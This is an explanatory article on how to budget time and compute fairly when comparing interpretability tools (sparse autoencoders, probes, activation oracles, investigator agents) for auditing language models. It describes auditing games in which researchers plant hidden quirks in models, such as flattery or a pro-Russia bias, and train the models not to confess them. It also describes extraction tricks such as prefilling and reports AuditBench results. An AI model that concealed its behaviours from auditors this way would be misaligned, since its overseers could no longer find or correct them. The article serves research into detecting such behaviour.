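# Equalizing time and compute budgets when comparing interpretability tools

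## The tools, the tasks and why their costs are hard to compare

Interpretability tools are methods for finding out what an AI model does and what happens inside it as it runs. To learn which tools work, researchers give several investigators the same problem and different tools, and see who solves it. These comparisons need a budget for time and compute, because more of either helps almost any method. One tool may need a long training run before anyone can use it but very little compute for each use afterward, while another can be used immediately but needs a little compute every time. Giving each tool the same budget can therefore favour one of them, and the winner can change depending on which reasonable budget the researchers choose.

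The *target model* is the model under investigation, usually a language model. It takes in text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and produces more text one token at a time. For every token, each layer computes a long list of numbers called activations. The weights are the fixed numbers, learned in training, that govern this computation. A *black-box tool* uses only the target model's inputs and outputs. A *white-box tool* reads or changes the target model's activations or weights, so its user needs to be given access to them.

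### Audits and planted behaviours

An *audit* is an investigation meant to discover behaviour of a target model that the investigator does not know about in advance. Anthropic's *building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes an audit of the company's model Claude Opus 4 before release, which looked for problems such as hidden goals and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Nobody knows beforehand what such an audit should find, so if the auditors find nothing, they can't be sure whether the model has no such problems or they missed them.

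Researchers get round this by planting the behaviour themselves. In what Anthropic calls an auditing game, one team trains a quirk into a model, and investigators who do not know what it is try to find it. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built *AuditBench*, a collection of such models, by training each model either on example conversations in which the assistant displays the behaviour or on invented documents that describe an assistant with that behaviour. The quirks range from constant flattery to a slight preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions.

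A model fresh from this training will often reveal its quirk when asked, which would make the task too easy. So the team uses adversarial prompts to try to make the model reveal the quirk, rewrites the replies that do, and trains the model on the rewritten versions. The team also checks that the quirk is present by testing the model in scenarios that should elicit it and comparing the results with those of the original model from before the quirk training. For scoring, the investigator submits a short list of guesses, and another language model, given the true answer, judges whether any guess matches.

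The way a team plants a behaviour in a model can favour some tools over others, regardless of budget. Training the model not to confess makes the behaviour harder to find by questioning, but doesn't directly hinder tools that read activations. A small, narrow training set can make the behaviour easier to find, because it can leave unusually clear traces in the activations. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained models to keep a secret word or to hide what they had learned about the user's gender. They mixed in at least ten times as much unrelated chat because they were concerned that such traces would make white-box methods look unrealistically good.

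Planted quirks may also differ from the problems that arise in ordinary training. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) therefore start from odd behaviours that models already have. They edit the prompt, run the model again, and record whether the behaviour changes. A tool scores well if it helps a language model predict which edits will change the behaviour. These predictions can be checked without planting anything, but predicting the effect of an edit is a narrower task than discovering a behaviour with no leads.

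### What each tool does

**Black-box questioning** means sending text to the target model and reading its reply. It includes prefilling, where the investigator writes the opening words of the model's reply. In an example from Cywiński and colleagues, the investigator asks for the model's secret, starts the reply with "My secret is:" and lets the model finish the sentence. In a *scaffolded tool*, a helper model writes and runs many such inputs, and the investigator reads the results.

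**Linear probes** are small classifiers trained to detect one named concept in a model's activations. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) compares them to thermometers placed at different points in a network. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a model represents that a request concerns hacking. The auditor collects requests labelled "hacking" or "harmless", records the activations for each, and fits one weight per activation so that the weighted sum is high for the first group and low for the second. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) uses probes of this family to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They add little computation there because the model computes its activations anyway. In an audit, however, someone has to choose the label before training the probe. A hacking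 probe would not reveal a hidden bias towards Russia, and nobody would build a Russia probe without already suspecting that bias.

**Sparse autoencoders** (SAEs) need no labels. An SAE is a second network that learns to rewrite the target model's activations as a handful of active *features* out of a very large dictionary. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, give the standard training objective. For an activation vector $x$, the SAE computes a list of feature values $z$ and from it a reconstruction $\hat{x}$, and training makes this quantity small:

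$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert \hat{x} - x \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1$$

The first term penalises bad reconstructions. The second penalises large feature values and pushes most of them to zero, more strongly as $\lambda$ grows. After training, the features have numbers but no names. A language model usually names them by comparing texts on which a feature is strongly active with texts on which it is not. In an example from Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope*, a public set of SAEs for the company's Gemma models, the phrase "I like cats" activates a feature for words about cats. An auditor looks for features that the prompt doesn't explain. If features about AI regulation keep appearing on generic prompts, for example, the auditor can question the model about that topic. Peng and colleagues argue that SAEs should be used to find concepts that nobody specified beforehand, and that other methods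 may work better for a concept that is already known.

An **activation oracle** is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. *Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model playing the game Taboo, which gives hints about a secret word, "tree", that it must never say. The researchers run that model on a prompt, copy some of its activations, and insert them at placeholder positions in a prompt to the oracle. The oracle's prompt also contains an ordinary question, such as what the secret word is, and the oracle replies in words. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) points out that an oracle may succeed by reconstructing the surrounding text from the activations and answering from that text alone. In that case, an investigator could have done as well by reading the conversation, without using an oracle.

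**Gradient attribution** scores how much each part of an input moved the output. The gradient measures how fast the output changes when one part of the input changes slightly. On its own it can mislead, since an output that has already levelled off has a gradient of zero even for the word that decided it. The remedy from Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, is to start from an empty baseline input $x'$, move in a straight line to the real input $x$, and add up the gradients on the way:

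$$\text{score}_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(x' + \alpha(x - x'))}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

Here $F$ is the output being explained and $i$ indexes the parts of the input. Between 20 and 300 gradient calculations usually approximate the integral well enough. The scores add up to the difference between the output at the real input and the output at the baseline. In one example, a network sorts questions by the kind of answer they need. The words "how many" correctly push it towards "number", but the name "charles" pushes it towards "yes or no", which is a flaw. The method needs an output to explain, so in an audit it helps mostly after something odd has turned up. *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026) uses attribution in this way, to trace a language model's errors back to particular words in the prompt.

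**Investigator agents** are language models that run the audit with the tools researchers give them. In an example from Anthropic, an agent uses an interpretability tool to hypothesize that its target recommends bottled water too often, then tests this by talking to the target. The agent built by Sheshadri and colleagues keeps a log of observations and a running list of suspected behaviours. Agents are popular in tool comparisons because people differ in skill and can play a given auditing game only once before they know the answer. An agent can start from the same blank state as often as the budget allows.

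These methods differ in when their costs arise. *Setup cost* is the time and compute a tool requires before its first use on a given target model, and *running cost* is the time and compute required for each further audit with it.

| Method | Setup for a new target model | Running cost |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box questioning | Next to nothing | Queries to the model, and time to write and read them |
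| Linear probe | Labelled examples and a short fit, again for each new thing to look for | Very little, where the activations already exist |
| Sparse autoencoder | A long training run on the model's activations, then names for the features | A light computation, and time to read lists of features |
| Activation oracle | Training a second language model, unless one exists for the same base model | One query to the oracle per question, and time to check the answers |
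| Gradient attribution | Next to nothing, given access to the weights | Dozens to hundreds of gradient calculations per output |
| Investigator agent | Instructions and software that mostly carry over from one target to the next | The text the agent reads and writes, plus the cost of its tools |

### Two analysts with 20 hours each

In an invented example, Ana and Ben each have 20 hours to find a hidden behaviour in the same model. Ana would need 15 hours of questioning the model. Ben would need only 10 with a finished SAE, but nobody has trained one for this model. Preparing it would take the equivalent of 12 hours, counting his own work and the bill for rented processors, converted to hours at his hourly wage. Ben's tool is faster if preparation is excluded, but if it is included he needs 22 hours and exceeds the budget.

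One way to make the contest fair is **equal time after setup**. Ben gets a finished SAE before the clock starts, then he and Ana each have up to 20 hours to investigate. Ben finishes first, at hour 10. The objection is that, including setup, Ben's side has used 12 more hours than Ana's.

Under **equal total spending**, Ben's preparation comes out of his 20 hours, which leaves him 8. That is too few, so Ana wins. A referee could instead let Ben keep the full 20 hours for investigation and raise Ana's budget to 32. Both then succeed, Ana after 15 hours and Ben after 22, including preparation. Equal totals make Ana's questioning a *budget-matched baseline*, a simpler method given the same amount of a stated resource as the tool it is compared with.

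Ana could reply that one audit is a strange thing to buy an SAE for, and Ben would agree. If the same SAE serves many audits of the same model, each should carry only a share of the setup. This is **equal spending per audit over many audits**. With a budget of $B$ hours per audit, a setup cost of $S$ hours and $N$ audits, the time left for investigating in each is

$$h = B - \frac{S}{N}$$

Over four audits, Ben has 20 − 12/4 = 17 hours for each. He needs 10, so he spends 13 hours per audit including setup, against Ana's 15. His method takes less total time than Ana's from the third audit on. The formula also connects the three readings. With $N = 1$ it gives equal total spending, and as $N$ grows it approaches equal time after setup. Much of the disagreement about which comparison is fair is about $N$, which has to be forecast because it counts only audits for which the old SAE still works,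 and a new version of the model may need a new one.

The single figure of 12 hours doesn't show how much of each resource a tool uses. Training an SAE takes processor time and waiting, but much less of an analyst's attention. If the run goes on overnight, a comparison that counts only *analyst hours*, the working time of human investigators, leaves out almost all of it, while a comparison in dollars includes its full cost. A team with a release date next week may care only about how many days the work takes. No exchange rate between these measures holds for everyone, because a laboratory with idle processors and two overworked auditors will weigh them differently from a university group with many students and little computing.

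Ben can question the model too. Most investigators with an SAE will do so, if only to check what the features suggest. The useful comparison is therefore between Ana's questioning and Ben's questioning plus the SAE. It measures *uplift*, the gain in success when a tool is added to what the investigator already had. With a fixed number of hours, uplift can be negative, because time Ben spends reading lists of features is time he can't spend questioning the model.

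### Which tool to use, and which tool to build

Which of the three readings is right depends on who is asking. An auditor with a model to examine this week has to choose among the tools that exist now, so money already spent on them is irrelevant. Google DeepMind has published SAEs for every layer of its Gemma 3 models, so for an auditor of Gemma 3, equal time after setup is the fair test. For a model without an SAE, the auditor still has to do the whole setup, so equal total spending is the fair test unless more audits of that model are likely. Some auditors can't use Ben's SAE at all, because it requires access to the model's activations. Cywiński and colleagues noted in 2025 that outside auditors generally had only black-box access to models before release.

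A laboratory or a funder instead has to decide which tool is worth building. None of the money has been spent yet, so all of it counts, and a sensible measure is the total spending divided by the number of audits the tool will plausibly serve. For a new kind of tool, the total also includes *development effort*, the work of designing and tuning the tool before it can be compared with others. The decision also depends on what else the money could buy. For example, whoever pays for Ben's SAE could have paid for a better set of automated questions for Ana.

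Experiments designed to answer the auditor's question can easily be misread as answering the funder's. Cywiński and colleagues chose base models that already had public SAEs. This is reasonable for a study of what the tools can find, but it leaves SAE training out of the budget. An activation oracle trained on a base model can also be used on variants that others fine-tune from it, without further training, so a comparison on those variants may leave out the oracle's training too. A funder deciding whether to train either tool for a new model has to add that training back into the budget before applying the result.

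## How large setup costs are and how much of them one audit should bear

Ben's SAE took the equivalent of 12 hours to prepare, but real setup costs vary widely. One SAE for one layer of a mid-sized model costs a few hundred dollars in rented computing, plus the cost of labels, while a suite for every layer can take tens of thousands of processor hours. An audit may need only the single SAE, so counting the whole suite in its budget can make the tool look hundreds of times more expensive than it has to be.

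### The cost of a single sparse autoencoder

To prepare an SAE, a team runs the target model on a large body of text, stores the activations, trains the SAE on them, and has a language model label the features. Researchers count compute in floating-point operations (FLOPs), which are single additions or multiplications. The compute for these steps depends on the number of weights in the target model ($P$), the number of tokens of text ($T$), the length of one activation vector ($d$), and the number of features ($M$).

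Running a model takes about one multiplication and one addition per weight for each token, so collecting activations from a model with $P$ weights over $T$ tokens takes about $2PT$ FLOPs. An SAE with $M$ features, trained on activations of dimension $d$, has about $2dM$ weights, half to turn activations into features and half to turn features back into activations. Training it takes about six FLOPs per weight per token, two to run the SAE and four to work out how to adjust the weights, for a total of about $12dMT$ FLOPs. Labelling the features takes about $2P_L tM$ FLOPs, where $P_L$ is the number of weights in the labelling model and $t$ is the number of tokens it reads and writes per feature. Storing the activations takes $4dT$ bytes at four bytes per number.

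This worked example uses an SAE with 131,072 features, trained on 8 billion tokens of text for one layer of Google's Gemma 2 9B. That model has about 9.2 billion weights, and its activation vectors have 3,584 numbers each. Google DeepMind used the same number of features and amount of text at every layer.

| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Run the model | 2 × 9.2 billion × 8 billion | 1.5 × 10²⁰ FLOPs |
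| Store the activations | 4 × 3,584 × 8 billion | 115 terabytes |
| Train the SAE | 12 × 3,584 × 131,072 × 8 billion | 4.5 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs |
| Label the features (70-billion-weight model, 1,000 tokens each) | 2 × 70 billion × 1,000 × 131,072 | 1.8 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs |

The estimates fit what Google DeepMind reports. Its paper gives about 100 tebibytes (about 110 terabytes) per location for this model. It also gives a training time of 45 milliseconds per batch of 4,096 tokens on eight of Google's TPUv3 chips. At that rate, 8 billion tokens would take about a day.

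Running the model to collect activations takes about three times as much compute as training the SAE. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) equates 3.8 × 10²⁰ FLOPs with roughly 210 hours on an H100, an Nvidia processor. At that rate, one successful run of both steps takes about 106 hours, or \$320 at an assumed rent of \$3 per hour. A team that tries five sparsity settings on the same activations pays for collection once and training five times, about \$620 in all.

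Storage can cost more than either. Google DeepMind calculated that keeping activations for 10 to 100 days was typically at least ten times cheaper than running the model again, but the comparison depends on the infrastructure. For a small group that rents disks at an assumed \$20 per terabyte per month, storing 115 terabytes costs \$2,300 a month, while running the model again costs about \$240. Such a group would do better to train the SAE while the model runs and store nothing, unless it expects to reuse the activations about ten times in a month. Compression can reduce the storage needed. In *CLT-Forge*, Draye, Palit and colleagues (2026) cut the stored activations for one training run from about 20 terabytes to about 4, mainly by recording each number less precisely.

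An audit may also need much less training text. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares SAEs trained on between 5 and 50 million tokens with one trained on 500 million. One test replaces the real activations with the SAE's reconstruction and measures how much of the model's ability to predict text remains. In one set of runs, cutting the training text from 500 million tokens to 5 million lowered this score from 0.961 to 0.945. A score for how well the features' labels fit fell further, from 0.78 to 0.69. An auditor works from the labels, so time spent on misleading ones may offset some of the money saved on training.

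### Labels can cost more than training

In July 2024 the research group EleutherAI published prices for labelling features automatically. Writing one explanation for each of a million features cost \$160 with the small model GPT-4o mini and \$3,400 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Explaining and scoring 1.5 million features would cost \$1,300 with Llama 3.1 or \$8,500 with Claude, compared with about \$200,000 with earlier methods. For the SAE in the worked example, explanations alone would cost between \$21 and \$450.

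Checking the labels is more expensive than writing them. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) reports a cost of about \$50 for 540 features, with \$5 for writing the explanations and \$45 for scoring them. At that rate, all 131,072 features would cost about \$12,000, nearly forty times the computing bill. Much of the gap between these prices and EleutherAI's probably comes from the amount of checking, since EleutherAI's scoring prices cover five examples per feature, while its full test uses 70.

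An auditor doesn't have to label every feature, though. If only 540 look relevant to the prompts in an audit, labelling them costs \$50. This turns part of the setup cost into a running cost, which favours the SAE most when there are few audits.

Labels also apply to only one SAE, so a new SAE needs new ones. In *SAEVerbalizer*, Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026) try to avoid this by training a language model to describe a feature directly from its direction in the target model's activations. The trained model also works on SAEs it wasn't trained on. Its best version agreed with the reference labels for 52% to 56% of features in two broad test sets, and for about 80% in a set of features that the SAE's training method tends to make more important. Agreement was much lower for late layers. The reference labels are also a language model's guesses, so a disagreement isn't always an error. At these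 rates, though, an auditor would have to check any label that mattered.

### Suites for every layer

In 2024 Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope, a set of more than 400 SAEs with over 30 million features, covering every layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B and a few layers of the 27B model. According to the paper, this took over 20% of the compute used to train GPT-3, and the stored activations took up about 20 pebibytes (22.5 petabytes). According to Google DeepMind's announcement, it took about 15% of the compute used to train Gemma 2 9B, not counting the compute for the larger model that helped teach the 9B model.

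The two percentages agree. Training a language model takes about six FLOPs per weight per token. GPT-3 has 175 billion weights and OpenAI trained it on about 300 billion tokens, while Google trained Gemma 2 9B on about 8 trillion:

$$\text{GPT-3: } 6 \times (175 \times 10^{9}) \times (300 \times 10^{9}) \approx 3.15 \times 10^{23}$$

$$\text{Gemma 2 9B: } 6 \times (9.2 \times 10^{9}) \times (8 \times 10^{12}) \approx 4.4 \times 10^{23}$$

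Fifteen percent of the second total is 6.6 × 10²² FLOPs, which is 21% of the first total. That much compute would take about 36,000 H100-hours and cost about \$109,000 at the assumed rental rate. It is about 350 times the compute for the single SAE in the worked example.

The compute needed to train a suite grows more slowly than the number of SAEs in it. As Ameisen and colleagues point out, collecting activations from all layers takes the same FLOPs as collecting them from one, because the model computes them all anyway. Gemma 2 9B has 42 layers, and Gemma Scope covers three locations in each. Training an SAE of the size above at each of these 126 locations would take about 30 times the compute of a single SAE, but 126 times the storage. The rest of Gemma Scope's compute and storage went to other SAE sizes, other sparsity settings and other models. An auditor who wants to know which topics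 a model represents in its middle layers needs almost none of these SAEs, though a researcher tracing a computation from layer to layer might need them.

The successor, released in December 2025, covers Gemma 3 models from 270 million to 27 billion weights, according to Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025). Producing it involved storing about 110 petabytes, roughly five times as much as its predecessor, and training over a trillion weights. The technical paper, also titled *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025), gives no total for compute, but it explains why tools that span several layers need so much. Such a tool needs a separate set of weights for every pair of layers it connects, so doubling the number of layers roughly quadruples both the weights and the computation. Skipping inactive features can make the computation grow only in proportion to the number of layers,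 but according to an appendix, the team did not find this worthwhile for the type of SAE it finally released.

### Transcoders and activation oracles

The main tools of this kind are cross-layer transcoders. A transcoder resembles an SAE but learns to imitate one of the model's processing steps instead of reconstructing activations. In a cross-layer transcoder, a feature at one layer can contribute to the output of every later layer, which makes it easier to trace how features influence one another. Ameisen and colleagues estimated the compute needed to train such transcoders for two Gemma 2 models. Draye and colleagues trained one for Llama 3.2 1B, a small model from Meta, in 17 hours on eight H100s.

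Activation oracles take far less compute to set up. Karvonen and colleagues trained theirs in 10 H100 hours for Qwen3-8B and in 90 hours on H200s, a newer Nvidia processor, for the larger Llama 3.3 70B. They trained a small set of weights added to an existing language model on about 65 million tokens, less than a hundredth of the text in the SAE example. The oracle also answers in words, so nobody has to label features afterwards.

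| Tool | Target model | Processor hours | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation oracle | Qwen3-8B | 10 (H100) | Reported |
| Activation oracle | Llama 3.3 70B | 90 (H200) | Reported |
| One SAE, 131,072 features | Gemma 2 9B | 106 (H100) | Formulas above |
| Cross-layer transcoder, 1 million features | Llama 3.2 1B | 136 (H100) | Reported |
| Cross-layer transcoder, 2 million features | Gemma 2 2B | 210 (H100) | Published estimate |
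| Cross-layer transcoder, 5 million features | Gemma 2 9B | 3,844 (H100) | Published estimate |
| Gemma Scope, whole suite | Gemma 2 2B, 9B and 27B | 36,000 (H100) | Converted from FLOPs |

Setup costs vary too much among white-box tools to call them all expensive. For models of 8 to 9 billion weights, compared with one SAE, an oracle takes about a tenth of the compute and a cross-layer transcoder takes about 36 times as much. All of these figures leave out salaries and the work of tuning a method until it trains well, which can easily cost more than the final run.

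### When a setup cost pays for itself

Suppose two tools are equally likely to succeed. One has no setup cost and costs $c_1$ per audit. The other costs $F$ to set up and then $c_2$ per audit. After $n$ audits, the total costs are equal when

$$F + n c_2 = n c_1, \qquad\text{so}\qquad n = \frac{F}{c_1 - c_2}$$

This is the break-even number of audits. For Ana and Ben, it is 12 / (15 − 10) = 2.4, so Ben's method took less total time from the third audit on.

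Suppose questioning costs \$6,000 per audit, and an SAE suite costs \$200,000 to set up and \$2,000 per audit. The suite saves \$4,000 per audit, so it recovers its setup cost after 200,000 / 4,000 = 50 audits, when total spending with either method is \$300,000. Including a share of the setup cost, each audit with the suite costs \$22,000 if the suite is used for 10 audits and \$3,000, half the cost of questioning, if it is used for 200.

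A setup cost of \$200,000 is realistic for a suite. At the prices above, Gemma Scope would need about \$109,000 for computing and another \$102,000 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to explain 30 million features, excluding storage and salaries. A single SAE with every label scored costs about \$12,500, so it breaks even much earlier, by the fourth audit if it saves the same \$4,000 each time. Adding a month of an engineer's work at an assumed \$20,000 moves that to the ninth audit, so the engineer's time matters more here than the price of processors.

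The break-even point depends heavily on the difference between the running costs. If auditors need longer to read the features and $c_2$ rises from \$2,000 to \$5,000, the suite needs 200 audits to break even. If $c_2$ reaches \$6,000, the suite never breaks even. The number of audits needed also rises when both running costs fall proportionally. If investigator agents take over the work and cut both to a tenth, the suite saves only \$400 per audit and needs 500 audits to break even, although automation also makes it easier to run many audits.

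If the tools succeed at different rates, the formula is no longer enough, because the evaluator must also decide how much the extra successes are worth.

### Charging all of the setup cost, or a share

Charging one audit for the whole setup makes sense if the audit causes the spending and nobody will use the tool again. Both conditions can hold for an outside auditor who gets access to a model's weights for two weeks and finds that no SAE exists. That auditor would lose money by paying \$12,500 for a fully labelled SAE to save \$4,000 of questioning. Training one SAE and labelling only the relevant features might cost \$370, but this is a much better option only if someone on the team can do it in a day or two. An activation oracle might need even less compute.

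If the developer already has an SAE and lends it to the auditor, the audit's budget should not include all the time and compute used to build it, because the developer didn't build it for the audit and will go on using it. The auditor should still budget some time to check the SAE, since it was made by the company under audit.

Dividing setup time and compute among audits makes sense for a tool that many audits will use. Ameisen and colleagues defend the large upfront investment in cross-layer transcoders on the grounds that it is spread over later uses. Each audit's share is only as reliable as the forecast of how many audits there will be.

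That forecast can be badly wrong if the developer replaces the model after three months. A laboratory that audits the model once a week will have completed only 13 audits. The \$200,000 suite will have saved \$52,000, leaving a loss of \$148,000. To break even in that time, the laboratory would have to run almost four audits a week. If researchers had expected 50 audits and divided the setup cost by 50, the suite would have appeared to cost the same per audit as questioning, but each audit would actually have cost more than \$17,000. Researchers can guard against this error by reporting the result for several numbers of audits instead of one.

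### Reusing an SAE when the model changes

The loss is smaller if the old SAE still works on the new model. Developers often release several fine-tuned versions of one base model, and most of the evidence on reuse concerns fine-tuning.

Google DeepMind tested SAEs trained on the base version of Gemma 2 9B on the chat version. Putting their reconstructions into the chat model harmed its predictions only slightly more than using reconstructions from SAEs trained on the chat model. The base SAEs did less well on a stricter measure, how closely the reconstructions matched the activations. The team guessed that fine-tuning mostly changes how strongly the model uses old features, and adds some new ones that have little effect on predicting the next word.

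*SAEPO* (2026) examined a small Qwen model before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics and code. Between 94.3% and 97.1% of the 1,000 most frequently active features were still in the top 1,000 afterwards. But *Do Sparse Autoencoders (SAEs) transfer across base and finetuned language models?* concludes that successful transfer depends on the model and the fine-tuning, and it reports poor overall performance on a fine-tuned Gemma 2B.

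These tests are less reassuring for audits than they look because they mostly measure common features and ordinary predictions. An auditor of a fine-tuned model wants to know what the fine-tuning added. A hidden behaviour may show up in a rare feature or in one that the old SAE lacks, so the SAE could pass every test above and still miss the behaviour.

Another common change is removing weights from a model so that it takes less compute to run. How well an existing SAE works afterward depends on how those weights are chosen. *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026) tested public SAEs on models pruned in different ways. On the unpruned Gemma 3 1B, the SAE fails to reproduce 1.1% of the variation in the activations. That rose to 2.4% when a method called Wanda removed half the weights. Deleting the smallest half instead raised it to 7.7%, and the average number of active features fell from 11.4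 to 4.5.

Gupte, Cai and colleagues (2026) ran a harsher test in *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training*. They trained two small models for five rounds, each time only on text the previous version had generated, and compared them with copies trained on the same amount of real text. The original SAE fitted the self-trained models worse with each round. In Gemma 2 2B, an early layer hardly changed while a late one changed a great deal. Training the SAE further on the new activations restored most of the lost fit.

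However, the repaired SAE was sometimes less useful than the comparison copy. In the smaller model, Pythia-160M, classifiers limited to the best one, two or five features still did worse with the repaired SAE, while classifiers that used all the features did about as well. The information was still there but spread over more features, which is a problem for an analyst who reads features one at a time. Gupte and colleagues found no such lasting loss in Gemma. Training purely on a model's own output is also much more damaging than a normal update, so these results are probably worse than what usually happens.

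If each new version needs such a repair, the break-even point moves. Let the repair cost $r$, let each version receive $a$ audits, and write $s = c_1 - c_2$ for the saving per audit. The first version needs no repair, so the number of versions $k$ needed to break even satisfies

$$F + (k-1)r = kas, \qquad\text{so}\qquad k = \frac{F - r}{as - r}$$

With five audits per version and a repair cost of \$10,000, the \$200,000 suite breaks even after 19 versions, or 95 audits, compared with 50 audits if it needs no repairs. If repairs cost \$20,000 or more, they cancel the savings from the five audits, and the suite never pays for itself.

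Starting from an existing SAE can reduce the training needed for a new model. McDougall and colleagues shortened training for their chat-model SAEs by fine-tuning the base models' SAEs. *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models with Model Stitching* reports that starting from a smaller model's SAE can halve the compute needed to train one for a larger model.

A more ambitious approach is to build one SAE for many models. *One Adapter Pair per Model* (2026) translates the activations of four model families into a common format and trains a single SAE on them. On a measure based on predictions, the shared SAE was 93.8% to 98.8% as useful as separate ones. That measure doesn't test how well the SAE helps find hidden behaviours. If the result holds there too, a new model would need only a new translator, and one SAE could serve far more audits.

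### Charging nothing for a public tool

An auditor whose target model already has a public SAE, as Gemma 3 does, can leave the time and compute used to train it out of the budget. Two of Meta's Llama models also have public SAEs, described in Goodfire's *Announcing Open-Source SAEs for Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B*. This exclusion applies only if the SAE fits the exact model under investigation, or a close enough version, and the auditor can read that model's activations. The budget should still include any work needed to label the SAE's features or adapt it to a fine-tuned version of the model.

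When researchers discussed negative results for SAEs, some complained about how much setup SAEs require. They accepted that SAEs can suggest hypotheses about a model, but doubted that they do so better than techniques that can be used on a new model without extensive setup. They also pointed out that black-box techniques work with limited access. An SAE could help and still not justify its setup if questioning the model would have suggested the same hypotheses.

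Open releases can spread the setup cost across many audits. Google DeepMind said it published Gemma Scope partly because the cost of training SAEs was keeping researchers outside industry from using them in ambitious work. At the assumed saving of \$4,000 per audit, a group that paid for a \$200,000 suite alone would need to run 50 audits to recover the cost. If 500 audits around the world used the same suite, each one's share would be \$400, a tenth of the saving.

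The reply is strongest for research on popular open models, where many people study the same weights for years. It is much weaker for an audit of a new model before release. No public SAE exists yet, only a few people have access, and the developer may change the model again within weeks. Unless an older SAE can be adapted with little time and compute, the developer has to spread the whole setup cost over its own audits.

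## What token and query limits count and what they leave out

Once the tools are ready, a comparison still needs a limit on the time or compute each audit may use. For human investigators, the obvious limit is hours. An investigator agent's speed depends on the hardware, so researchers usually limit tokens or tool calls instead. Each unit measures only part of the work, and two audits that match in one unit can differ widely in another.

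### Units of budget

The narrowest unit in common use is the agent's own tokens, meaning the text the investigator agent writes, including its notes and instructions to tools. It leaves out the text the agent reads and everything other models write.

A turn limit caps how many times the agent may act. *Audit tools of the trade* (2026) gives every auditor 60 turns and varies the extra material it receives, such as a codebase. An auditor with more to read can use many more tokens in the same 60 turns. A tool-call limit has a similar weakness, because one call may look up a single number while another starts a hundred model runs.

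Researchers can also limit the number of queries, or inputs sent to the target model. This makes sense when access to the target is scarce, as it is for an outside auditor who pays for each request. But a query limit doesn't count the computation done on a query's results, and a white-box tool can process the activations from a single query for hours.

Dollar and total compute budgets cover more than token and query limits do. A dollar budget includes everything with a price, though prices vary between providers and change over time. Total compute includes the operations of every model involved, even during setup, but outsiders can't calculate it for a commercial model whose developer keeps its size secret.

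*When No Benchmark Exists* (2026) shows how far these units can diverge. It reports the average token use of two automated auditing tools, SimpleAudit and Petri, which both use an auditor model to question the target and a judge model to score the conversation.

| Tokens per run | SimpleAudit | Petri |
|---|---|---|
| Written by the auditor | 8,000 | 11,000 |
| Read by the auditor | 136,000 | 456,000 |
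| Read and written by the judge | 77,000 | 139,000 |
| Read and written by the target | 201,000 | 111,000 |
| Total | 422,000 | 717,000 |

The two auditors write similar amounts. Petri uses 1.7 times as many total tokens as SimpleAudit, but SimpleAudit puts 1.8 times as many tokens through the target. A researcher could therefore say that either tool uses more tokens, depending on whether they count all tokens or only those that pass through the target.

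Dollars give yet another picture because providers charge different prices for reading and writing. They also give a discount for caching, which means storing the part of a conversation that a model has already processed. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) lists prices for Claude Opus 4.7 of \$5 per million tokens read, \$0.50 if they are cached, and \$25 per million tokens written. Of the 456,000 tokens that Petri's auditor reads, 306,000 are cached. At these prices, ignoring the small surcharge for storing text in the cache, the auditor costs

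$$0.306 \times 0.50 + 0.150 \times 5 + 0.011 \times 25 \approx 1.18 \text{ dollars}$$

The text it writes is 2% of its tokens and 23% of its bill. Without caching, the same work would cost \$2.56.

Agents read so much because they usually go back over the whole conversation at every turn. Meridian Labs' *Running Audits*, the manual for the current version of Petri, names the turn limit and the shortening of old history as the two main ways to control cost. If an agent writes $g$ tokens per turn and receives $r$ tokens in reply, then over $n$ turns it reads about

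$$R \approx \frac{n^2}{2}(g + r)$$

Suppose two agents each write 25,000 tokens, in 100 turns of 250. One agent uses a tool that returns 250 tokens per turn, and the agent reads about 2.5 million tokens in all. The other uses a tool that returns 1,500 tokens per turn, and that agent reads about 8.8 million. Under a limit that counts only the tokens an agent writes, their budgets are equal.

### AuditBench's design and results

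AuditBench, Sheshadri and colleagues' collection of models with planted quirks, uses this kind of limit. Its 56 target models are versions of Llama 3.3 70B, four for each of 14 behaviours. Two of the four learned the behaviour from example conversations and two from invented documents. In each pair, one model learned not to confess through supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on replies rewritten to remove confessions. The other learned through Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), which also trains a model away from the original confessions and makes the behaviour harder to find.

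The investigator agent is Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. In the default configuration, it can only chat with the target and set the target's system prompt, the standing instructions for a conversation. Twelve other configurations each add one tool. The agent continues until it has written 25,000 tokens, excluding tool outputs, and then submits up to ten guesses. The team ran each configuration 16 times on every target, for 896 runs per configuration.

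The default agent found the planted behaviour in 35.5% of runs. Three black-box techniques made almost no difference when the agent had to use them by itself. They were prefilling, user sampling (the target writes the next message of an imaginary user) and text completion (the target continues a piece of raw text outside any chat). With these, the agent scored between 34.5% and 35.0%. Scaffolded versions did much better:

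- text completion reached 58.0%;
- user sampling reached 53.2%;
- prefilling reached 51.6%.

These figures come from the latest version of the paper. The earlier announcement has slightly different numbers, such as about 37% for the default agent, because the team later found an error in the KTO training data, retrained the affected models and repeated all the experiments.

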